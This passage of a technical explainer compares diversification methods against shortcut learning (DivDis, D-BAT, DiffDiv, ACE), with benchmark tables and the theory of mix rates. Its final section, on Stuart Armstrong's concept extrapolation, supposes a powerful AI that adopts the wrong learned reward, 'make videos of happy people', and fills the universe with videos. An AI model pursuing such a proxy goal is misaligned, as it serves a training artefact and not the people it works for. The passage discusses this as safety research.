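$$-\ln(0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10) = -\ln 0.86 \approx 0.15$$

A second model that answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, which is more than it would get for disagreeing. Two undecided DivDis heads, by contrast, have no mutual information.

Pagliardini et al. train the models one after another because training them together was unstable. Joint training also tended to lose the simplest rule, which may be the intended one.

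### Why contradiction should help

The theoretical argument bounds the first model's error on the unlabeled target data, which can't be measured directly. It assumes that at least one rule gives the right answers on both source and target data. That rule must be among those that fit the source labels, so the first model can't be wrong on a larger share of the target data than the share on which it disagrees with the most different of those rules. If none of them disagrees with the first model on more than 30% of the target data, the first model is wrong on at most 30%. Training the second model is a search for the rule that disagrees most. A large network can probably find one that disagrees almost everywhere, which would put the bound near 100% and make it barely informative.

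Pagliardini et al. also prove, for a simple case, that the second model learns the feature the first model ignores. Color and shape each take the value 0 or 1, both match the label in the source data, and the first model uses only color. The target data contain only the two color-shape combinations missing from the source data.

| Color | Shape | Data | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
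| 0 | 0 | Source | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Source | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Target | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Target | 0 | 1 |

The source labels determine the second model's answers in the top two rows, and the penalty determines them in the bottom two. The second model's answers then match the shape in every row.

They argue from a similar case that DivDis uses the wrong measure. If target points in the square from Lee and colleagues' experiment come only from the two unlabeled quarters, the left-right rule and the upper-lower rule give opposite answers at every point, so their mutual information is as high as it can be. If one model uses the upper-lower rule, minimising mutual information leads the other to the diagonal rule, while maximising disagreement leads it to the left-right rule. They are right about this case, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment the two rules were independent. Which measure is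 better depends on how often the features conflict in the target data.

### What D-BAT achieved

The table gives average accuracy for the better of two models. In the first three tasks, the shortcut and the intended feature are completely correlated. The last column shows results when the unlabeled data came from different conditions than the test data.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled test data | D-BAT, other unlabeled data |
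|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with color as the shortcut | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing, with digits as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Cars and trucks, with digits as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tumors) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The gains are large when the correlation is complete. In the last column, the classifier of cars and trucks had to disagree on pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats, and this helped much less. The 90.1% for digits comes from an easier task with five digits instead of ten, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. On Office-Home, D-BAT made no difference in the second setting, where ordinary training also scored 51.7%.

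The researchers used labeled validation images to choose the better model, and in the first three tasks the shortcut in those images was random. DivDis uses the same kind of extra information in its second stage.

It is unclear how much of the 13-point gain on Camelyon17 came from disagreement, because the best weight for the disagreement penalty was one millionth. Across all the experiments, the weight ranged from one millionth to 1. Pagliardini et al. explain that large networks need a small weight because they can easily find ways to disagree that are unrelated to the source features. For example, a network can reverse its answers on target images, the problem that led Lee and colleagues to prefer mutual information. If reversing answers is easier than learning a second feature, D-BAT adds a new shortcut.

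### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

D-BAT can also show when a prediction is unreliable. If two models give "cow" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, their average is close to 0.5, even though each is confident.

Pagliardini et al. trained pairs of models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the other eight digits as the unlabeled data. They tested the pairs on artificial images made by blending a zero with a one, or by exaggerating the difference between them. Pairs of ordinary networks were uncertain only about images near the boundary between the two digits, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about images far from the boundary that looked like neither digit.

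In a second experiment, sets of four networks learned to recognise five kinds of object and then classified images from an unrelated collection. Ordinary networks often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT networks mostly stayed below 0.7. On familiar images, the D-BAT networks were almost as accurate as the ordinary ones, scoring 91.2% compared with 92%.

### Substitutes for target data

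Several groups have tried to keep the reward for disagreement without collecting target data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) makes models disagree on the training examples that are hardest for them. The method compares only one random pair of models at each step, which keeps computation low enough to use it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs.

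They tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. A single model scored 37.9%. Averaging five models gave 43.0% with their method, 37.8% with D-BAT and 36.3% with DivDis. D-BAT and DivDis used drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects as unlabeled data.

Hard examples probably can't replace target data when the shortcut and the intended feature are completely correlated. A badly lit cow on grass is hard to classify, but both the animal and the background still indicate "cow". Yunis found that restricting training to difficult examples either gave the same solutions as random ensembles or ran into shortcuts. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes heads that agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. This may help detect unfamiliar images, but a blurred photograph of a cow on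 grass still shows the two together.

### Generating the missing combinations (DiffDiv)

A generated image could show a cow on sand even if no real photograph does. This is the idea behind DiffDiv, which Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. The figures here are from the version they presented at a 2025 ICLR workshop.

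DiffDiv first trains a diffusion model on the source images, in which all the features are completely correlated. The model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The researchers then use it to generate 3,000 images and train 100 classifiers to fit the real labeled images while disagreeing on the generated ones. They try five measures of disagreement, including DivDis's mutual information.

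The method depends on the diffusion model generating combinations of features that were missing from its training data. In one data set of simple shapes, each shape always had its own color, size and orientation. Scimeca and colleagues used a classifier trained on all combinations to count how many generated images showed a new one. Early in training, many did, but they didn't look much like the real data. Late in training, the images looked realistic but rarely showed new combinations. The paper calls the stage in between "originative", when the images were fairly realistic and some of the combinations were new. This stage lasted from about 10 to 100 passes through the data for the shapes, and from about 450 to 800 and 1,000 to 1,200 for two collections of faces.

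The table shows the largest share of classifiers that stopped relying mainly on the shortcut under any of the five measures. Without a reward for disagreement, all 100 relied on it. The last two columns give average accuracy on images like the source data, first without a reward for disagreement and then with DiffDiv's most effective measure.

| Images | Shortcut | Left it, real unlabeled images | Left it, DiffDiv | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
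|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Color | 16% | 11% | 100% | 79% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 14% | 9% | 86% | 65% |

(The paper's text gives 14% for real images of shapes, but its table shows 84% of the classifiers still using color.)

The generated images had some of the effect of real ones. But according to the abstract, this kind of training is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts, and at least 77% of the classifiers still relied on them. The loss of accuracy is also a bad sign. All the features predict the label in images like the source data, so a classifier that switched from color to shape could still score close to 100% on the simple shapes. Many classifiers must have stopped fitting the source data well instead of finding another rule that fits it.

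Scimeca and colleagues also counted a classifier as leaving the shortcut if it scored higher on a test of some other feature, even if that score was low. Accuracy on the other features rose by an average of 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the data and the measure of disagreement. Their earlier workshop paper, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), reported larger shifts, with up to 25% of classifiers leaving color and 46% leaving ethnicity. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on training details.

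DiffDiv also depends on stopping the diffusion model at the right time. Scimeca and colleagues propose training classifiers on images from several stages and looking for a large rise in disagreement with a small loss of accuracy. This doesn't require labels for the shortcut, but it means training many sets of classifiers. They also chose the weight of the disagreement term using real images in which the features were uncorrelated, so a user without such images would have to choose it another way.

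It is also uncertain how often diffusion models will produce the missing combinations. The simple shapes have four features with three values each, and the source data contained three of the 81 possible combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) that the number of different combinations in the training data matters more than the number of images. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on new combinations fell as the researchers removed more combinations from training. But these experiments tested whether a model could produce a combination on request, whereas DiffDiv only needs new combinations to appear by chance in some images, which is easier.

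### Choosing between the methods

| | Gradient penalty | D-BAT | DiffDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data | None, or varied images for the version with fewer models | Images in which the features conflict | None, if the diffusion model generates suitable images |
| Training | Up to 96 small classifiers at once | Usually two full networks in sequence | A diffusion model and 100 full networks |
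| What has to differ | The parts of the input that affect each model's answer | The answers on target images | The answers on generated images |

The gradient penalty needs the least compute. Teney and colleagues ran all their original experiments on one laptop, mostly by training small classifiers on top of a fixed network, but Pagliardini et al. point out that these classifiers can't use a feature the fixed network has already discarded. D-BAT trains whole networks, and its experiments on the three natural data sets took about two weeks on a data-center GPU, including the search for good settings. DiffDiv probably needs the most compute per data set, since the user may have to train 100 networks for each of several stages of the diffusion model.

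Comparing gradients works best when the features are in different parts of the image, like the blocks of a collage. Scimeca and colleagues note that it may work less well when features overlap, as skin tone and face shape do. Comparing answers can separate overlapping features, but only with images in which those features conflict. When such images are available, D-BAT has the strongest results. When they aren't, the evidence for the gradient penalty is better than for DiffDiv, though it comes mainly from artificial collages.

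## How far the results depend on the unlabeled data and the network

DivDis rewards heads for making independent predictions on the target data, while D-BAT rewards models for making opposite ones, so the two should work best on different target data. Harold Benoit, Liangze Jiang, Andrei Atanov and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and IBM Research tested this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (ICLR 2024). They ran both methods using the published code and varied the target data, the network and the number of predictors. They assumed that the user always picks the best predictor, so their results show only whether training produced a good classifier, not whether a user would have chosen it.

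### Changing how often the features conflict

The mix rate is the share of target examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels. At a mix rate of 0, the features never conflict, so neither method can separate them. If both features are balanced, they are independent at a mix rate of 0.5.

Benoit and colleagues began with the square from the DivDis experiments. The first model already uses the shortcut, the upper-lower rule, and the second should learn the left-right rule. They trained DivDis's models one after the other, as D-BAT does, so that the two methods differed only in their penalties.

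At a mix rate of 0.5, DivDis finds the left-right rule. D-BAT doesn't, because its penalty rewards contradicting the first model in all four quarters, including the two where the source labels show that the first model is right. If the penalty is strong enough, the second model simply reverses the first. At a mix rate of 1 the outcome is reversed, as Pagliardini et al. had argued, and DivDis learns the diagonal rule. For a mix rate $m$ between 0.5 and 1, the angle between DivDis's boundary and the correct one is

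$$\arctan\frac{2m-1}{m}$$

At 0.75 the angle is about 34 degrees, which puts one sixth of the square on the wrong side. At 1 it is 45 degrees, which puts a quarter on the wrong side.

The same pattern appeared in images of digits stacked on cars and trucks, or on coats and dresses. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Tuning the penalty weight separately for each mix rate didn't fix this, even with balanced validation data.

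The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where hair color was the intended feature and gender was the shortcut. The table shows average accuracy.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |

Each method did best at the mix rate expected for it, but scored less than two points lower at the other method's best rate. D-BAT did not outperform the other method even at a mix rate of 1.

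Unequal group sizes may explain this. If the two features have the value 1 on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the target data, they can be independent only at a mix rate of

$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

In Daniels and colleagues' version of the task, 98% of the conflicting faces are dark-haired women and 2% are blond men. Target data with a mix rate of 1 contain only these two groups, so the features conflict on 100% of the faces. By the formula, independent features with the same proportions would conflict on 96%, which is nearly as many. If the faces in the EPFL experiment were split similarly between the two groups, DivDis's penalty would have been close to its minimum there too.

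Daniels and colleagues later repeated the comparison on six data sets, using a standard image network and the language model BERT, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because in some of the data sets neither feature is much simpler than the other. Its first model can then learn a blend of the two features, so training the second model to disagree with the first doesn't clearly separate them.

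### Most ways of disagreeing are meaningless

Even when the target data suit the penalty, the penalty leaves most of the second head's behavior undetermined. Suppose the first head labels 50 of 100 target photographs as cows. A large enough network can fit the source labels and still give any of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sets of labels for the target photographs. About $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ of these sets also have 50 cow labels and are exactly independent of the first head's labels, so DivDis's penalties are as low as possible for all of them. Even if people could name a million features, almost none of these sets would match one.

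Training more predictors doesn't solve this in principle. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $N$ target examples and two possible labels, there can be $2N-1$ predictors that all fit the source data, of which no two agree on more than half of the target data, and none of which is right on more than half. Suppose the correct answers for four target photographs are cow, cow, camel, camel, written 1100. The seven other predictors could answer

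$$1111,\quad 0000,\quad 1010,\quad 0101,\quad 1001,\quad 0110,\quad 0011$$

Any two of these agree on at most two photographs. The first six are each right on two, and the last is wrong on all four. The general proof uses Hadamard codes, which are sets of binary strings in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Such codes exist for some values of $N$, including powers of two. With 1,024 target photographs, a user could have 2,047 very different classifiers, none more accurate than random guessing.

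The proof shows that such a collection exists, but not that training would find it. To see what training does find, the researchers used a trained predictor's outputs as labels, trained two new networks on them from different seeds, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. High agreement means the labels follow a rule that this kind of network learns easily.

On the bird photographs, agreement was 0.84 for the intended labels and 0.55 for random target labels. With networks that started from random weights, agreement was 0.89 for D-BAT's answers and 0.91 for DivDis's, so both methods had found regular patterns. But the patterns were mostly not the type of bird, since worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis. When the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, agreement was 0.86 for both methods, while worst-group accuracy rose to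 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis.

The diversity penalty rules out the first predictor's rule, and what replaces it depends largely on which rules the network learns most easily. Those rules needn't match human categories. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found many ways to label a standard image collection that networks learn reliably but that differ from the categories people use.

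### Changing the network

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the completely correlated bird photographs and on Office-Home, in which the network has to recognise 65 kinds of everyday object in a new style of image. The table shows six of the ten combinations, with worst-group accuracy for birds and average accuracy for objects. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods of pretraining on images without labels.

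| Network and pretraining | Birds, ordinary | Birds, D-BAT | Birds, DivDis | Objects, ordinary | Objects, D-BAT | Objects, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, labeled images | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, labeled images | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
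| Transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The best network beat the second best by about 10 to 21 points, depending on the task and the method. Success on one task didn't reliably predict success on the other. The transformer pretrained on labeled images was the best choice for objects, but with DivDis it did worse on birds than ordinary training did. ImageNet accuracy didn't help in choosing a network either, since the MAE transformer had the highest accuracy but wasn't the best for objects.

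The bird results are the stronger evidence. On the object task, most of the variation between networks already appears with ordinary training. D-BAT never added more than about six points and DivDis usually made the results worse, so that task mainly shows that some networks recognise objects better than others.

DivDis's best result on birds, 70.5%, is also well below the 82.4% in the original paper. To make the comparison with D-BAT fair, the researchers turned off DivDis's random changes to the training images and used a different copy of the data set. Such details can apparently matter as much as the choice between the two methods.

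The best network can also change with the target data. To show this for D-BAT, the researchers split ten kinds of object into two groups of five and used the group as the intended label. They added two shortcuts, one that is easiest for a simple fully connected network to learn and one that is easiest for a ResNet-18. The intended label and both shortcuts agreed on every source image.

| Shortcut that always conflicts with the intended label | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
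|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the other shortcut conflicted with the intended label on half of the target images. D-BAT's first model learns whichever shortcut its architecture prefers. A second model trained to contradict it recovers the intended label only if that shortcut conflicts with the label on every target image. The mix rate that matters therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Pairing a vision transformer with the ResNet-18 gave the same pattern, though less sharply.

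This artificial case was built to make one network fail, but Daniels and colleagues got a related result on the ordinary bird photographs. When they trained D-BAT's first model on labels for the background instead of the bird, the second model's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

### Later tests with pretrained models

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the DivDis and D-BAT penalties on a vision transformer pretrained on a collection larger than ImageNet, retraining only its last two layers. They counted how many different answers five models gave to each slightly corrupted ImageNet photograph, with five meaning complete disagreement. An ordinary ensemble averaged 1.09, while DivDis and D-BAT both averaged 1.04, so the penalties produced no extra diversity. When the researchers used test labels to pick the best of the five models, simply varying the training settings between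 models beat both methods.

The ImageNet experiment doesn't directly test complete correlation, because ImageNet has no single shortcut that always matches the label. The D-BAT models were also trained all at once, which D-BAT's inventors had found unstable. Still, the result suggests that a penalty that separates two features in a small network may do little when most of a large network is fixed.

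The kind of data matters too. Yunis found no gain from diversity penalties in language models but did find one in image networks. Image networks trained to differ from one another in how they represent the similarities between examples learned clearly better features than a plain ensemble.

### Adding more predictors

If two predictors miss the intended rule, a third or fourth might find it. Benoit and colleagues tried more predictors with the second-best network for each method and task, to see whether it could then match the best network.

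| Task and method | 2 predictors | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best network, 2 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Birds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Objects, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Adding more models or heads brought no meaningful gain. On birds, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, so the second remained the best. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. The researchers suspect this is because their version averages the penalty over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two heads can be identical and barely affect the average. Penalising the most similar pair instead might work better, but they didn't test this.

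Extra predictors can help when there are more features to find, as in the four-image collages. They can also help when the user averages the models instead of choosing one. Rubinstein and colleagues' method scored 48.7% on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects with five models, and 53.8% with 50. The EPFL result shows only that more predictors couldn't make up for the wrong network on these two tasks.

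Large reward models have a similar limit. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with HyRe, an evenly weighted ensemble picked the more harmless of two replies 50.9% of the time. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised accuracy to 57.7%, but fine-tuning the model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%, so the heads evidently contained only part of what the task required.

### When the user doesn't know the shortcut

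These results make the methods harder to use for the people who most need them, those who don't know what the shortcut is. They can't count the conflicts to estimate the mix rate, whereas someone who knows that the background is the shortcut can collect target photographs with a suitable mix rate and pick the matching penalty. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate, or giving each predictor a different architecture and pretraining, which doesn't require an estimate.

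A few target labels could provide an estimate of the mix rate. If an ordinary model has learned only the shortcut, it is wrong on exactly the target examples where the features conflict, so its error rate on the target data equals the mix rate. With 40 randomly chosen labels, the estimate would usually be within about 16 percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to tell 0.5 from 1. The estimate would be misleading if the model had learned a blend of features.

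One could also train two predictors with each method on each of the ten networks and use labels to choose among the resulting 40 candidates. By the bound for random querying, this choice takes 237 labels when the best candidate is 25 points ahead of the next, compared with 141 for choosing between two. The 96 extra labels are a small burden compared with the computing time for twenty training runs. Daniels and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that it needs only a lower bound on the mix rate.

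## Requiring disagreement on only some inputs (ACE)

Daniels and colleagues published ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in September 2025. It trains heads to disagree on only part of the target data. If the user expects the animal and the background to conflict in at least 10% of the target photographs, ACE trains the heads to disagree on about 10% of them and applies no penalty to the rest. The user therefore has to supply a lower bound on the mix rate, whereas DivDis and D-BAT work best at one particular mix rate.

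Two features can conflict in two ways, since the first can indicate "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. ACE handles each pattern separately. With more than two features, the mix rate counts every target example on which they don't all agree. $F$ heads have $2^F - 2$ patterns of disagreement, so four heads would have 14, but all the experiments use two heads.

### How ACE picks the examples

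Suppose there are 1,000 target photographs and the user assumes a mix rate of 0.1. By default, ACE divides this rate equally between the two patterns, which gives $1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$ photographs for each.

ACE first scores every target photograph for each pattern. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second heads give to "cow". The score for "cow, camel" is $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the score for "camel, cow" is $(1-p_1)p_2$. The table shows possible scores early in training.

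| Photograph | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Score for "cow, camel" | Score for "camel, cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a desert | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Cow on grass | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

For each pattern, ACE takes the $k = 50$ photographs with the highest scores and trains the heads as if the pattern were the correct label. If $T_{10}$ and $T_{01}$ are the two sets of photographs, the penalty is

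$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\ln p_1(x) - \ln(1-p_2(x))\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\ln(1-p_1(x)) - \ln p_2(x)\big]$$

The cow in the desert adds $-\ln 0.70 - \ln 0.80 \approx 0.58$ to the first sum. If the heads' probabilities move to 0.95 and 0.05, its contribution falls to 0.10. The 900 photographs outside the two sets don't affect the penalty. ACE multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds it to the usual cross-entropy on the source data. It then adjusts the network and scores the photographs again.

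The first scores are unreliable because the heads have barely learned anything, so ACE starts with an assumed mix rate of zero and raises it after each pass through the data. If the rate reached 0.1 in five equal steps, $k$ would be 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50.

The method amplifies existing differences between the heads. If the animal and the background are about equally easy to learn, an ordinary classifier tends to be unsure about a cow in a desert. Two heads with different starting weights may then lean toward different labels, and the penalty pushes their predictions further apart.

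It also rewards confidence, because a head that answers 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss for every selected photograph. This moves the head's decision boundary away from the selected photographs and into a gap between clusters of similar ones. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also tend to lie in such gaps. If so, a head will tend to treat all cows in deserts alike rather than divide them arbitrarily, but this isn't guaranteed.

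ACE selects inputs within small batches. The image experiments used batches of 64 target images, so an assumed rate of 0.1 means selecting three images per pattern. If each pattern really occurs in 5% of the data, about 37% of batches will contain fewer than three examples of a given pattern, and ACE will then push the heads to disagree about an image on which the features agree. It therefore seems sensible to assume a rate somewhat below the true one.

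### When the correct rules have the lowest penalty

Daniels and colleagues ask whether each method gives the lowest possible penalty to the correct pair of rules when they are applied with full confidence. If a method doesn't, successful training will lead away from the correct answer.

With D-BAT, this requires a mix rate of 1. When both rules classify a cow on grass as a cow, the probability that they disagree is 0, and D-BAT's penalty of $-\ln 0$ is infinite. Pagliardini et al. give the penalty small weights, but these don't change which answers minimize it.

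DivDis requires the features to be independent. Take hair color and gender in the photographs of faces. At a true mix rate of 0.10, 76% of the people in the target data have dark hair and 69% are men. If hair color and gender were independent, the share of dark-haired women and blond men would be

$$0.76 \times 0.31 + 0.24 \times 0.69 \approx 0.40$$

The true share is only 0.10. The correct pair of rules has a mutual information of about 0.3, while a wrong pair that disagrees on 40% of the faces could have a mutual information of 0. The table gives the same calculation for other mix rates and for the sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut.

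| True mix rate | Rate DivDis needs, faces | Rate DivDis needs, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

DivDis's condition is nearly met at the higher mix rates and holds on the faces at a mix rate of 0.75. It fails most clearly when the shortcut and intended features rarely conflict. Such conflicts are probably rare in most settings outside benchmarks, since a shortcut that often failed would be easier to notice.

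For ACE, the correct pair gives every conflicting example a score of 1 for its pattern and every other example a score of 0. If at least 50 of the 1,000 photographs show each pattern, all the selected photographs are real conflicts and the penalty is 0. If only 30 show one of the patterns, ACE also selects 20 photographs on which the features agree, and the correct pair is penalized for them. The correct pair therefore has the lowest penalty whenever the assumed rate doesn't exceed the true one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* had proved the narrower conditions for the other two penalties on a simple two-dimensional task.

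The condition applies to each pattern separately, which is a problem for the face data. At a mix rate of 0.10, 1,000 faces include about 98 dark-haired women and two blond men, so ACE can't find 50 blond men. For unbalanced data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that takes the 100 highest scores regardless of pattern. In their tests, this variant did better on unbalanced data sets and the original did better on balanced ones. The difference was significant, so a user needs to know roughly how the conflicts divide between the patterns as well as how common they are.

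The condition is also weak. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training meets it too, because the correct pair of rules fits the source labels perfectly. A low assumed rate causes a milder form of the same problem. If the features conflict on 500 photographs and ACE requires disagreement on only 100, two heads can use the same rule for the other 400 and still have a penalty of 0.

### Tests with complete correlation

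Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six data sets with complete correlation. Three were simple and balanced: clusters of points in a square, digits stacked on clothing, and digits stacked on cars and trucks. The other three were versions of the bird, face and sentence-pair benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used for DivDis, with a different pair of features for the faces. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with assumed mix rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and measured how much each method improved on ordinary training, counting accuracy on both the intended feature and the shortcut.

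ACE 0.1 did best of any method when the true mix rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. Both results fit the theory, since a bound above the true rate requires false disagreements and a bound far below it constrains the heads too little. ACE therefore still depends on the mix of the target data, but users can adjust it to what they know about that data. Gradually raising the assumed rate made ACE 0.5 much better at low mix rates but helped ACE 0.1 only a little.

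The combined score probably overstates ACE's advantage over DivDis for someone who wants only the intended feature. On the bird and face datasets, DivDis was less accurate on the shortcut than on the intended feature, which lowers its combined score but doesn't matter to a user who only needs a bird classifier. Daniels and colleagues also used test labels to decide which head belonged to which feature, so the comparison doesn't test choosing a head without those labels.

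ACE has a clearer advantage in tuning. The researchers chose its settings by the total loss on held-out source and target data, without any target labels. This is useful because people who need these methods usually have few or no target labels. For ACE, this loss correlated almost perfectly with performance on the test data, while for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. Source loss alone would have been a bad guide for ACE, since the runs with the lowest source loss tended to do worse on the test data.

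### Tests with incomplete correlation

The next table shows results on the ordinary Waterbirds data when all the heads trained on the bird labels.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
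| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE 0.5 beat DivDis in worst-group accuracy by only 3.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between DivDis's runs, so the two may be about equally good at recognising birds. ACE 0.5's accuracy varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. It was also far better at recognising backgrounds, even though the labels of the 240 birds on the wrong background penalise a head that uses the background. Its more confident disagreement on the target data apparently outweighed this penalty.

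The assumed rate mattered greatly here. ACE 0.1 had a valid bound, because the features conflict in about half of the target images, but its worst-group accuracy was barely above that of ordinary training. A user who cautiously chooses a low bound may therefore get little benefit.

Giving one head labels for the bird and the other head labels for the background raised ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. That is still well below Just Train Twice's accuracy when tuned with group labels, so giving the exceptions more weight looks like the better method when the source data contain exceptions and the groups are labeled.

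### Estimating the mix rate

A user who doesn't know the mix rate can try to infer it from ACE's loss. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 target photographs contain a conflict, 50 for each pattern, the heads can disagree confidently on real conflicts alone at any assumed rate up to 0.1. At 0.2, ACE must also select 100 photographs on which the features agree, where confident disagreement should be harder to achieve. Losses at different assumed rates are roughly comparable because the penalty is an average over the selected photographs, so the user can train with a range of rates and choose the highest one before the held-out loss rises sharply.

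Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image data sets, varying both the total mix rate and the rate of the rarer pattern. The loss indicated the true mix rate very well on the two sets of stacked images and moderately well on birds and faces. Real photographs differ in many ways besides the two features, so when no inputs remain where those features conflict, a network can probably use some other difference to disagree, and the loss barely rises.

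The ACE paper uses a cutoff based on the 20th percentile of the losses and describes it as somewhat ad hoc. The cutoff was chosen with knowledge of the true mix rates and the test results, so these tests don't show how well it would work on new data. The procedure also needs many training runs, so labeling a few target examples may be cheaper.

The paper names this sensitivity to the assumed rate as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. The other is that heads can disagree about unrelated features. The paper suggests borrowing methods that make a network represent source and target examples more similarly, so that the heads can't use incidental differences between them, but it doesn't test this.

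### Concept extrapolation

ACE grew out of work by Stuart Armstrong, a cofounder of the Oxford company Aligned AI, on what he calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept from the narrow setting in which it was defined to a more general one. In the paper's example, doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain always followed. After surgeons learned to stop and restart a patient's heart, these features no longer always occurred together. An AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons. The paper calls this kind of breakdown model splintering.

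Armstrong discussed the idea in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, and gave an example of why the unlabeled data matter so much. Suppose every labeled image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each zero also predicts the label, so there are really hundreds of features. Unlabeled images of a zero above a one show that the upper and lower digits can differ. If the unlabeled images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful features would be different.

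Armstrong also applies the idea to an AI system's goals. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the reward functions "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit its training data. A powerful system that adopted the second might fill the universe with videos. Armstrong thinks that a system with a good model of the world could also find the first fairly easily, because actual people explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proved.

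If nobody can say which reward is right, the system could pursue a conservative mix of the two, for example by maximising

$$\ln R_1 + \ln R_2$$

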